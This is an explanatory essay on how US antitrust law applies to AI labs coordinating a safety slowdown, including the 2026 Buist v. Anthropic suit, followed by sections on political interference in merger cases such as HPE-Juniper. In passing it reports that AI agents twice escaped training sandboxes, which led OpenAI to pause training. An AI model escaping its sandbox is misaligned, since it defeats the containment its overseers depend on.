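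Each of these arrangements would also help a plaintiff. Labs that sign a written commitment know what to expect from one another, but the commitment is also the agreement that the plaintiff has to prove. When a lab notifies its rivals of a failed test, it creates a record of competitors discussing their unreleased products. Inspectors who verify that training has stopped also document the fall in output. If a lab must pay a penalty for starting again early, it will struggle to claim that it was free to decide alone.

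Price-fixing cartels also depend on inspections and penalties. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartel members are always tempted to undercut one another in secret, so a cartel lasts only if they can detect cheating. Removing the inspections and penalties from a pause agreement could make it harder to challenge under antitrust law, but would also remove each lab's reason to trust the others.

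### Watching rivals and deciding alone

A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, so every lab could lawfully pause at the same time if each decided for itself. Suppose Lab A announces that it will hold back its next model for 60 days. Labs B and C read the announcement, conclude that they now have time to test for longer, and do so. Lawyers call this parallel conduct. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that following a rival's prices without an agreement is not unlawful in itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it threw out a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because the customers who sued had described similar behavior but no facts that pointed to an agreement.

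Courts infer an agreement when there is evidence beyond similar behavior, such as private talks before the change or a step that would have made no sense for a company acting alone. If labs say that none of them can risk pausing unless all do, simultaneous pauses would look like the result of a deal. A lab is safer if it has a reason to pause that would hold whatever its rivals did. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

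Open invitations carry legal risk too. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum price. Most of the distributors went along in several cities, and the Court inferred an agreement among them without direct proof that they had spoken to each other. Each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan needed all of them. If a public essay asks rival labs to slow down together and labs publicly accept, a court could make a similar inference. The class action that subscribers filed in September relies on such statements, although the subscribers accept that each lab may slow down on its own, as the Associated Press reported.

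Inviting a competitor to coordinate can also create legal risk even if the competitor doesn't accept, because the FTC enforces a separate statute that does not require an agreement. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, with using an investor call to invite its only rival to end a price war.

A one-sided promise carries less antitrust risk than an exchange of promises. In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would have to accept its assistance, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

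### The 1969 smog case

The closest US precedent on slowing innovation is the Justice Department's January 1969 lawsuit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing devices that reduced air pollution. The companies shared their patents on such devices without royalties and, according to the government, agreed on a date before which none would install a new device. The government also alleged that they agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers in 1964, the carmakers found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

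The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting fault. They promised to license their existing patents on pollution controls without royalties and not to agree to hold back such controls. Because they settled, no court ruled on which test applied, so the case is good evidence of how the government viewed an agreement to slow innovation but leaves the law largely unsettled. European regulators later fined carmakers over a similar agreement.

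The carmakers delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas AI labs would delay a dangerous one to make time for safeguards. This difference is important, but a pause could come to resemble the carmakers' arrangement, which they had also presented as cooperation on a public health problem. Labs that met regularly to manage a pause might also agree that none would add an expensive safeguard until all were ready, leaving customers with less safety than competition would have given them.

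Antitrust law also did little for the people who lived with the smog. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that farmers who blamed it for crop damage could not sue the carmakers for treble damages, because they were outside the part of the economy that the alleged conspiracy had targeted. Courts disregard people outside the affected market both when they decide who can sue over an agreement and when they weigh its benefits.

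### A 90-day halt, worked through

Suppose four labs that together have most paying chatbot users sign a one-page agreement to stop all frontier training for 90 days, while each lab's own researchers look for better ways to monitor its models. Their current models stay on sale, but the next ones will arrive about three months late.

Under the per se test, subscribers would show the court the page and argue that four competitors had agreed to develop less. The labs would reply that a safety halt is a new kind of agreement and should be judged under the rule of reason. They could not call the halt ancillary to a joint project, because their researchers work separately and they have none. The subscribers would probably win this argument, and the rest of the case would be about damages.

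If the judge chose the rule of reason, the subscribers would first have to show that the four labs had market power and that the halt had delayed better models. The labs would then point to benefits for customers, such as models that take fewer unwanted actions. The subscribers would answer that the labs could have achieved this with fewer restrictions, either by each pausing on its own or by sharing their monitoring research while they kept training. The labs would have a better answer if they had stopped only models that failed a shared test and had agreed to resume as soon as the monitoring worked. As written, the agreement would probably fail under the rule of reason too, though that outcome is less certain.

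To work out the damages, suppose the labs have 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and that the delay made three months of service worth 5% less:

- 10 million subscribers × $20 × 3 months = $600 million in fees
- 5% of $600 million = $30 million in losses
- $30 million × 3 = $90 million in treble damages

The labs would also owe the subscribers' legal fees. If the subscribers collected the full amount from one lab, that lab could not make the others pay their share, because the Supreme Court ruled out such claims in 1981.

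The 5% is the hardest number to defend, because nobody can observe the models the labs would have released without the halt. If the loss were 1%, the damages would be $18 million. If business customers spent ten times as much as the subscribers and also lost 5%, total damages would be $990 million.

A large lab that feared a disaster might accept a bill of $90 million, but a court order ending the agreement could worry it more, because the order might come while the danger remained. Section 1 also carries criminal penalties of up to $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an individual. Criminal charges over a public agreement on safety are unlikely, because the Justice Department normally prosecutes only secret deals to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets.

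### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes something between voluntary pausing and an agreement to pause. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. These gaps make the proposal legally safer, but they would make it harder for the labs to trust one another.

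The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), though he acknowledged that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. He proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

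If the labs accepted such limits, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to sell worse products than competition would have produced, and could quote Altman and Brockman, who write that competition "drives progress" and gives people choice. But the labs could answer, as they couldn't with a full halt, that each could still sell as much as it liked, at any price, and improve its models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

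Courts have condemned agreements about what goes into a product. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against macaroni makers who had agreed to use less durum wheat during a shortage. The court treated this as price-fixing because the agreement was meant to hold down the price of the wheat. Labs that agreed to cap capability to gain time for monitoring would have a different purpose, so a judge would be less likely to apply the per se rule. The risk would still be high, though probably lower than for the 90-day halt.

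Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), describing Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt "individually". Pachocki had asked for an industry standard with a first limit on development, which sounds more like an agreement. If each lab chose its own limit, justified it with its own evidence and stayed free to change it, a plaintiff would have a weak case. If every lab adopted the same number in the same week, the case would look more like *Interstate Circuit*. The plaintiff could also ask what the labs had said to one another, since The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had told employees about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed.

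Kaplan also published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with others on shared measures. This is fairly safe legally, because a shared measure is a technical standard and customers can read the published scores too. Developing shared measures would take some work, however. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers the Anthropic models' score per piece, so a simple comparison would make them look much closer to any fixed limit. The labs could avoid trading details about unreleased models by publishing a common test text and scoring each word instead of each piece.

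Kaplan also notes that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A lab could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable. Preventing this would mean limiting more of what the labs do, which would give customers more to challenge in court.

The labs could reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on how to measure capability and leaving each lab to set its own limit. But OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and a lab that set a stricter limit than its rivals would still fall behind.

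## What does the 2026 lawsuit over an AI slowdown claim?

*Buist v. Anthropic*, now before a federal court in California, raises many of these questions. The case arose from a few days in September 2026 when the heads of the leading labs discussed slowing down, mostly in public.

### From the essay to the lawsuit

On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. It called for labs in democratic countries to coordinate, for each lab to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and for governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic promised to give evaluators that access whatever its rivals did. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press.

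His rivals answered the same day. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward.

On September 14 Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan. Four subscribers sued on September 18.

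### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Their only claim is that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages, a court order ending the agreement and a jury trial.

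The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their deal in the open, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance, whereas price-fixing plaintiffs usually look for secret meetings. Stan notes that the plaintiffs in this case cite only executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they also allege some activity behind the scenes, where a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

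The subscribers support any company that decides on its own to slow down for safety. They object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", as quoted by So (2026) in *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach*. They do not claim that the labs invented the danger, and their lawyer also says that AI is dangerous, which makes it harder for the labs to win sympathy by proving it.

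The plaintiffs also argue that the labs' request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. This is weak evidence. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination "will require government support", which suggests he thought the labs could not yet do them lawfully. Altman said OpenAI would not wait to begin giving the public confidence in its safety work, and much of that work needs no waiver. But he said the same day that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and a jury might connect the two remarks. The plaintiffs can win a civil case even without proving that the labs meant to break the law.

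### Do the public statements add up to an agreement?

Companies do not violate Section 1 by sharing an opinion. The Supreme Court has asked for evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" (*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite*, 1984). That commitment can be public. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the court hearing *Buist*, let a jury decide in a 1990 case whether oil companies had agreed on gasoline prices. One reason was that the companies had publicly announced changes to their dealer prices, which rivals could then match.

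The oil companies had announced prices, and their prices had moved together. The labs' statements were much vaguer. Altman's clearest promise was about evaluators, which would not by itself slow AI development. Musk promised nothing, and Hassabis linked the essay to a standards body that he had proposed two months earlier. None of the three named a speed, a date or a model to hold back, so their statements did not amount to an agreement to slow down.

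The working group could matter more than the posts. Its members were probably within the law if they discussed test methods, but if they discussed how much to slow down, the subscribers may have evidence of the agreement they allege. The subscribers can find out only through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The cooperation that Lehane confirmed did not include SpaceXAI, so the case against Musk's company rests largely on his three-word post.

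A statement that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in July also helps the plaintiffs. According to Levine, it acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signers had in effect said that no lab would want to slow down alone, and courts can treat it as a sign of an agreement when companies take a step that none would want to take alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), which gave them further reason to keep up with each other. But the argument works only if the companies did slow down.

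The labs can ask the judge to dismiss the case before discovery. At that stage the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make an agreement plausible. The claim against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might survive, mainly because of the working group, but the one against SpaceXAI probably would not without more evidence.

### Did anything slow down?

The subscribers concede they cannot yet point to a worse product. They date the agreement to September, and models take months to develop, so any effect on products would appear later. They argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and when they plan to release new models.

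The government could bring a case without waiting for such effects. The Supreme Court held in 1913 that the agreement itself is the offense under the Sherman Act, even if nobody acts on it. Private plaintiffs who want damages must also show that the violation caused them a loss.

The labs' later conduct does not settle the matter. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI had paused for a second time that month after agents again escaped from a sandbox. Each pause had its own reason, and the subscribers say they accept pauses of that kind.

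By late November the labs were still describing limits on progress as proposals. Altman and Brockman called for limits on November 30. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in his second essay, including a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Labs that had already agreed on limits in September would have had little reason to propose them two months later. The subscribers could answer that the companies had agreed to slow down and were still negotiating by how much, but they would need evidence that the companies had committed to this, beyond holding talks.

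### What did the subscribers lose?

The plaintiffs say they paid the same subscription price for a worse product than competition would have given them, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". People pay for a chatbot partly because the company keeps improving it, so slower improvement makes the subscription worth less.

The theory is reasonable, but the alleged slowdown would be hard to measure. An economist would normally compare the product before and after the agreement. That comparison could mislead here because Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Models could improve faster after September than before it and still improve more slowly than they would have without a deal. Comparing the four companies with developers outside the alleged agreement could also mislead, because if Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models,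 as the US labs allege, a slowdown in America would hold them back too.

Any loss per subscriber was tiny when the suit was filed, six days after the essay. Six days of a $20 monthly plan cost about $4, so if the service was worth 5% less than it should have been, each subscriber lost 20 cents. Courts accept rough estimates of how much a plaintiff lost, but only after the plaintiff proves that there was some loss. The damages claim would become stronger if a slowdown lasted and outsiders could see it.

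The request for a court order is easier to support. Under Section 16 of the Clayton Act, plaintiffs can seek one if they show a significant threat of loss, so the subscribers don't have to wait until better models fail to arrive. The judge could order the companies to end an agreement but would be unlikely to order them to develop AI faster. The subscribers also accept that each company may slow down on its own, so even a complete victory might leave the pace of development unchanged.

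### Do subscribers have standing?

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. The subscribers have a good initial argument for it, because the Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay can sue. They are also much closer to the alleged harm than the farmers whose claims failed in the smog litigation, since they buy the product that the companies allegedly held back.

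The plaintiffs' harder problem is showing an actual or imminent injury, which federal courts require. A judge may decide that a delay in models nobody has seen is too speculative. The labs could also argue that people who subscribed through Apple's App Store bought from Apple. Federal law generally lets only direct buyers recover damages, and in *Apple v. Pepper* (2019) the Supreme Court treated iPhone users as buying apps directly from Apple.

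The plaintiffs could also have trouble suing as a class. They need one method of calculating damages for everyone in it, but a programmer who uses Claude all day loses more from a delayed model than someone who uses it for recipes. OpenAI's terms of use have also required most American consumers to take disputes to individual arbitration, which could remove many ChatGPT subscribers from the case. Even then, Claude subscribers could still sue OpenAI, because members of an illegal agreement are liable for one another's sales.

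### The right to petition the government

The labs will probably also rely on the *Noerr–Pennington* doctrine, which protects companies that jointly ask the government to act. The doctrine is named after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, railroads had paid for a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, and had disguised it as the work of independent groups. The Court held in 1961 that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act, even though the railroads wanted to harm their competitors. In 1965 it applied the same rule to coal companies and a union that had lobbied the Secretary of Labor.

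The doctrine covers Amodei's request for a waiver and the July statement, which asked the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to what the companies allegedly agreed to do without government approval, not to such requests.

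| What the labs might do | Does the doctrine cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress together for an exemption | Yes, even if they would profit from it |
| Campaign in public for a legal speed limit | Yes |
| Meet to draft a proposal to the government | Probably, while they discuss only the proposal |
| Agree to hold back models until Congress acts | No |
| Adopt a private standard and hope that regulators copy it | Usually not |

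The protection does not cover restraints on competition that the companies impose themselves. In the 1990 case, the defense lawyers who went on strike in Washington, D.C., also argued that they were petitioning the city for higher pay. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the lawyers had used the boycott to get the law they wanted. Labs that slowed down together to pressure Congress would be in the same position.

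Private standards have caused similar trouble. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited more than 200 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic tubing. Many governments adopted the association's code as law, but the Court still held that the makers were not immune from antitrust law, because the association was not a government. If labs wrote their own limits and expected Congress to adopt them later, they would run the same risk.

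In the 1965 case, the Court said a judge may admit evidence of lobbying that the doctrine protects if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct. The subscribers could therefore show the jury the waiver request, but the request could not itself be the violation, so they would still have to prove a separate agreement to slow down.

### Where the case stands

The suit, No. 3:26-cv-10693, is before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins in the Northern District of California. As of October 3, the court had not ruled on the claims, and none of the four companies had responded. According to Levine, OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the other three companies' responses were due the next day. The judge scheduled the first case conference for December 23. A magistrate judge can decide such a case only if every party consents, so a district judge may take it over.

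The subscribers sued without waiting for the Justice Department or the FTC, and the administration's hostility to the labs' request did not affect the subscribers' legal right to sue. Private suits are also cheap to threaten because plaintiffs who lose do not normally have to pay the companies' legal fees. A case that survives a motion to dismiss can expose years of internal messages about safety, release plans and rivals, and companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid this.

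That prospect could discourage labs from discussing safety openly. A lab's lawyers may now tell executives not to praise a rival's safety proposal in public, although the public learns more from a published essay than from a private call. Private talks would not be legally safer, and a secret agreement would look worse to a jury.

An early dismissal would give the labs limited protection. The judge would probably let the plaintiffs file a new complaint, and they could add the November proposals to it. If the case ended before the court certified a class, the ruling would bind only the four people who sued. Other subscribers, business customers and state attorneys general could still bring their own cases over the same statements.

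## How can politics enter an antitrust decision?

*Buist* is a private lawsuit, but the government decides what happens to most large mergers. Career lawyers and economists at the agencies investigate and recommend what to do, and presidential appointees decide whether to follow their recommendations. Politics can enter through the choice of those appointees, orders from the White House, lobbyists' access to senior officials, the choice of which companies to investigate, and the terms of a settlement.

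### Appointments and dismissals

The president nominates the attorney general and the assistant attorney general who leads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The Senate must confirm both, but the president can fire either at any time. A president who wants a different antitrust policy can usually get it by choosing people who already support it.

Congress designed the FTC to be more independent. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner over policy, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was more like a court's or legislature's than the executive's.

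In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the permitted grounds and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues on the government's behalf. Because these are executive tasks, he concluded, the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* but left open whether some bodies outside the ordinary executive branch could keep their protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors five to four, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends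 For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026).

The FTC's leaders now have the same reason to please the White House as the Antitrust Division's leaders, and Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as equally beholden. The firings also removed the minority-party commissioners, who could see the evidence in each case and warn the public in a dissent when the majority dropped a strong case or settled it on weak terms. The law still limits each party to three seats, but nothing requires a president to fill the others.

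The old arrangement had political problems too. Roberts argued that officials independent of the president often become more obedient to Congress, whose members also want to protect favored companies and local employers. But with five commissioners, influencing one was rarely enough to decide a case.

### The ITT affair

A president can also intervene in a single case. The best-documented example involves ITT, a telephone company that had grown into a conglomerate with businesses including hotels and rental cars. Richard Nixon's Justice Department sued to undo several of its acquisitions, including Hartford Fire Insurance. On April 19, 1971, Nixon telephoned Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, and ordered him to drop an appeal in one of the cases. Nixon's taping system recorded the call. Nixon withdrew the order within days, after Attorney General John Mitchell advised against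 it. That summer the department settled, and ITT kept Hartford in return for selling several smaller companies.

In 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published a memo, which he attributed to an ITT lobbyist, that linked the settlement to the company's offer to help pay for the Republican convention. The lobbyist said the memo was not hers. Kleindienst, whom Nixon had nominated for attorney general, told senators the White House had not interfered. In 1974 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for failing to testify fully.

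Nobody proved that ITT had bought the settlement. The department also had an ordinary reason to settle, because it had been losing the ITT cases in the lower courts. So even a recording of a president giving an order does not establish why the government later settled.

### What a judge can review

Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act, named after Senator John Tunney. It applies when the Justice Department wants to end a civil antitrust lawsuit with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The process has four main steps:

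1. The department publishes the proposed terms and explains them, including the alternatives it considered.
2. The company discloses its contacts with the government about the settlement, except talks between its lawyers in the case and the department.
3. The public has 60 days to comment, and the department must respond.
4. The judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest, looking mainly at its effects on competition.

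In 1995 a federal appeals court, ruling on a settlement with Microsoft, told judges that they should rarely reject one unless it made a "mockery" of their role. In 2004 Congress amended the Tunney Act, which governs court review of the Justice Department's antitrust settlements, to make clear that judges have more power than that. But the act still covers only some of the ways a case can end.

| What the government does | Who outside the agency must approve it |
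|---|---|
| Never opens an investigation | Nobody |
| Investigates a merger and lets it proceed | Nobody |
| Sues, then drops the case with the company's agreement | Nobody |
| Settles a Justice Department lawsuit by consent decree | A judge, under the Tunney Act |
| Settles through the FTC's own procedure | Nobody, though the public can comment |
| Takes the case to trial | A judge, who rules on the merits |

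States and private plaintiffs can still sue in all of these situations. The states that challenged Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. won concessions, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*.

Officials can therefore do a company a favor most safely before anyone files a complaint. They decline to sue for many ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence or a shortage of staff, so outsiders can rarely tell when a decision not to sue was a favor. This is one reason researchers have looked for political influence in statistics on merger outcomes instead.

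Officials can also open an investigation to punish a company. In 2020 John Elias, a career lawyer at the Justice Department, told Congress that Attorney General William Barr had ordered full reviews of ten mergers between cannabis companies because he disliked the industry. The department's internal ethics office concluded that the Antitrust Division had acted reasonably. Whichever account is right, a long review takes up the companies' time and adds to their legal fees, even if the government never has to justify it in court.

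### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells computing equipment to businesses, agreed to buy its rival Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The Justice Department sued to block the deal a year later, at the start of Trump's second term. HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. Together with the market leader, Cisco, they held more than 70% of the market. Juniper had raised its share from 1.7% in 2019 to 10.7% in 2024, largely with Mist, a system that uses AI to find and fix network problems. HPE had trained its sales staff to compete against Mist in a program called Beat Mist.

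Much of what happened next is public only because a group of states obtained documents and testimony. Judge P. Casey Pitts summarized this evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) and noted that neither HPE nor the department meaningfully contested the states' account.

HPE hired three well-connected people in January 2025. William Levi had recommended candidates for senior Justice Department jobs after Trump's election. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, who soon became head of the Antitrust Division. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the vice president and the CIA director. Davis had at first welcomed the lawsuit on social media, writing that the government must sue when a merger cuts three competitors to two.

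In April HPE offered to license Mist's AI software to another company. It also offered an "Invest in America" plan that included more than $70 billion in U.S. spending over five years, a larger factory in Wisconsin and $50 million for university engineering programs. On April 30 HPE's team met Omeed Assefi, one of Slater's deputies, at a private club in Washington, and one HPE executive left thinking they had a deal.

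The rest of the Antitrust Division's leadership disagreed. They wanted HPE to sell all of Juniper's business serving offices and campuses, including Mist, because a license would leave the merged company's market share unchanged. Slater's deputy Roger Alford later testified that she had "objected vehemently" to the investment plan. He also said she had told him that Davis threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. His evidence about the threat is secondhand, but his evidence about the negotiations is firsthand and supported by emails. On June 4 another deputy, William Rinner, promised in a speech that the division would not "hash out merger settlements over martinis".

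HPE then appealed to officials above the division, which it says kept changing its position and ignored the deal's benefits to national security. Schwartz and an HPE executive had already met senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department. In June HPE took its case to Chad Mizelle, the Justice Department's chief of staff, who handed the talks to Stanley Woodward, another senior official. Woodward settled the case on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial was due. HPE sent him a draft of the public explanation that the department normally writes itself.

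Under the settlement, HPE had to sell Instant On, a networking business aimed mainly at small and medium-sized companies, and license the source code for Mist's AI features. Carl Shapiro, an economist who testified for the states, put Instant On's market share at 0.1%. HPE's last draft also included the investment plan and a promise not to raise prices for a year, but the department removed both.

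Removing the investment plan mattered because a factory in Wisconsin does not help a university in Ohio that has to pay more for its wireless network. If officials accept such promises, a large company with something to offer politicians can win approval that a smaller one cannot. HPE says there was no side deal. The FTC's settlement with the advertising company Omnicom raises a related concern because it dealt with the political use of advertising budgets.

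### The dismissals

In July 2025 the department fired Alford and Rinner for "insubordination". Alford testified that he later learned the real reason was their objections to the HPE settlement. He also publicly accused Mizelle and Woodward of having "perverted justice", and said that officials were resolving cases based on political connections instead of legal merits. Losing his job gave him reason to be angry, but as a Trump appointee he had no obvious partisan motive to attack the administration.

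Slater left in February 2026, days after another of her deputies resigned. Alford and several news reports say that Davis lobbied Trump to fire her. Dismissals like these can influence even cases without lobbyists, because the remaining officials know what happened to those who objected.

Assefi, who had met HPE's team at the club, became acting head of the division. Samia (2026) reported in *DOJ Antitrust Chief Assefi and Dhillon, Department’s Civil Rights Head, Consider Leaving* that by April he was considering a move to private practice. In late June Woodward took direct charge of the division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Woodward, by then the associate attorney general, had settled the HPE case despite the division's opposition. Trump nominated Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the Federal Communications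 Commission, for the permanent job. Several Democrats challenged his independence at his confirmation hearing on August 5, as Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reported. Woodward was still running the division while Candeub waited for a vote.

### The ruling on the settlement

Thirteen Democratic attorneys general, from twelve states and the District of Columbia, joined the court's review to oppose the settlement. At a March 2026 hearing, the government's lawyer called the dispute a "political diversion", according to a transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

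On August 12 Judge Pitts found that both sides had broken the Tunney Act's disclosure rules. HPE had left out Schwartz's contacts with the Justice Department, as well as meetings with intelligence and defense officials. The department had claimed that a trial was the only alternative it considered, but it had also weighed a much larger sale of assets, the investment plan and the price promise. The judge decided that these failures did not justify rejecting the settlement, because the states had since revealed the missing facts.

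The judge then approved the settlement, although he wrote that the merger might well reduce competition and that the remedies would provide only limited help. He had no power to block the merger himself, so he compared the settlement with what would probably happen if he rejected it. The department might lose at trial, since the merged company's market share would be about 27%, below the 30% at which courts usually presume harm. Or it might drop the lawsuit, and HPE would then get Juniper without conditions. He added that the act did not let him reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it.

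Under this reasoning, the less willing the department is to fight a merger, the easier a weak settlement is to justify, because the judge has to assume that the department might drop the case. In The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, a legal scholar whose work the judge had cited argues that the judge misunderstood his role and gave his blessing to corruption. Other experts wondered whether the Tunney Act still had any practical effect, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026).

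The act did at least make the facts public, but only because the judge let the states gather evidence and they spent months doing so. The states can still sue to undo the merger.

The department treated the ruling as vindication. A senior official said that no customer had objected during the comment period and that the attorneys general had wasted a year on "rumored disagreements", according to MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026). The lack of customer objections is modest evidence in the department's favor, since large buyers often complain when they expect a merger to raise prices. But the disagreements were more than rumors, since the judge found that the department's leaders had overridden the Antitrust Division's staff.

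There is strong evidence that connections got HPE a hearing it would not otherwise have had, but weaker evidence that they produced a worse result than an honest official would have accepted. Division staff may have advised against suing, and the government faced a real risk of losing at trial. If the leaders settled mainly because intelligence officials wanted the deal, the decision would still be politicized, because national security is a separate aim from competition, but that would be a different fault from rewarding a friend.

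### AT&T and Time Warner

Critics suspected politics behind the lenient decision in the HPE case, as they had behind an earlier lawsuit over AT&T's planned purchase of Time Warner. When AT&T agreed to the roughly $85 billion deal in October 2016, Trump, then a candidate, promised to block it. Time Warner owned CNN, whose coverage he often attacked. His Justice Department sued in November 2017.

Several facts made the government's suit to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner look politically motivated. The government had not taken a vertical merger, one between a supplier and its customer, to trial for about 40 years. Before Makan Delrahim took over the Antitrust Division, he had said he didn't see the deal as a major antitrust problem. In 2019 *The New Yorker* reported that Trump had told his economic adviser, Gary Cohn, to make sure the Justice Department sued, and that Cohn had not passed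 on the request.

The theory behind the lawsuit was nevertheless conventional. AT&T owned DirecTV, a satellite service that competed with cable companies, which needed Time Warner's channels. Before the merger, Time Warner would lose a lot of money if it withdrew its channels from a cable company. Afterward, some of the cable company's unhappy customers would switch to DirecTV, so AT&T would recover part of the loss. It could then threaten a blackout more credibly and demand higher fees. Shapiro, an economist who had served in the Obama administration and later criticized the HPE settlement, made this case at trial. Delrahim had also explained publicly why he preferred having merging companies sell businesses to accepting promises about their future behavior, which gave him a reason to reject AT&T's offer of arbitration.

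AT&T asked for records of the White House's contacts with the department, but Judge Richard Leon refused because the company had not shown enough evidence that the government had singled it out. He ruled for AT&T in June 2018 after finding that the government had not proved its theory, and an appeals court agreed in February 2019. Neither court decided whether politics had caused the lawsuit. Trump's hostility to the deal is well documented, but no public evidence shows that it determined Delrahim's decision. The case more clearly shows how a president's remarks can damage trust in a lawsuit that may have been legitimate.

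### Priorities and favoritism

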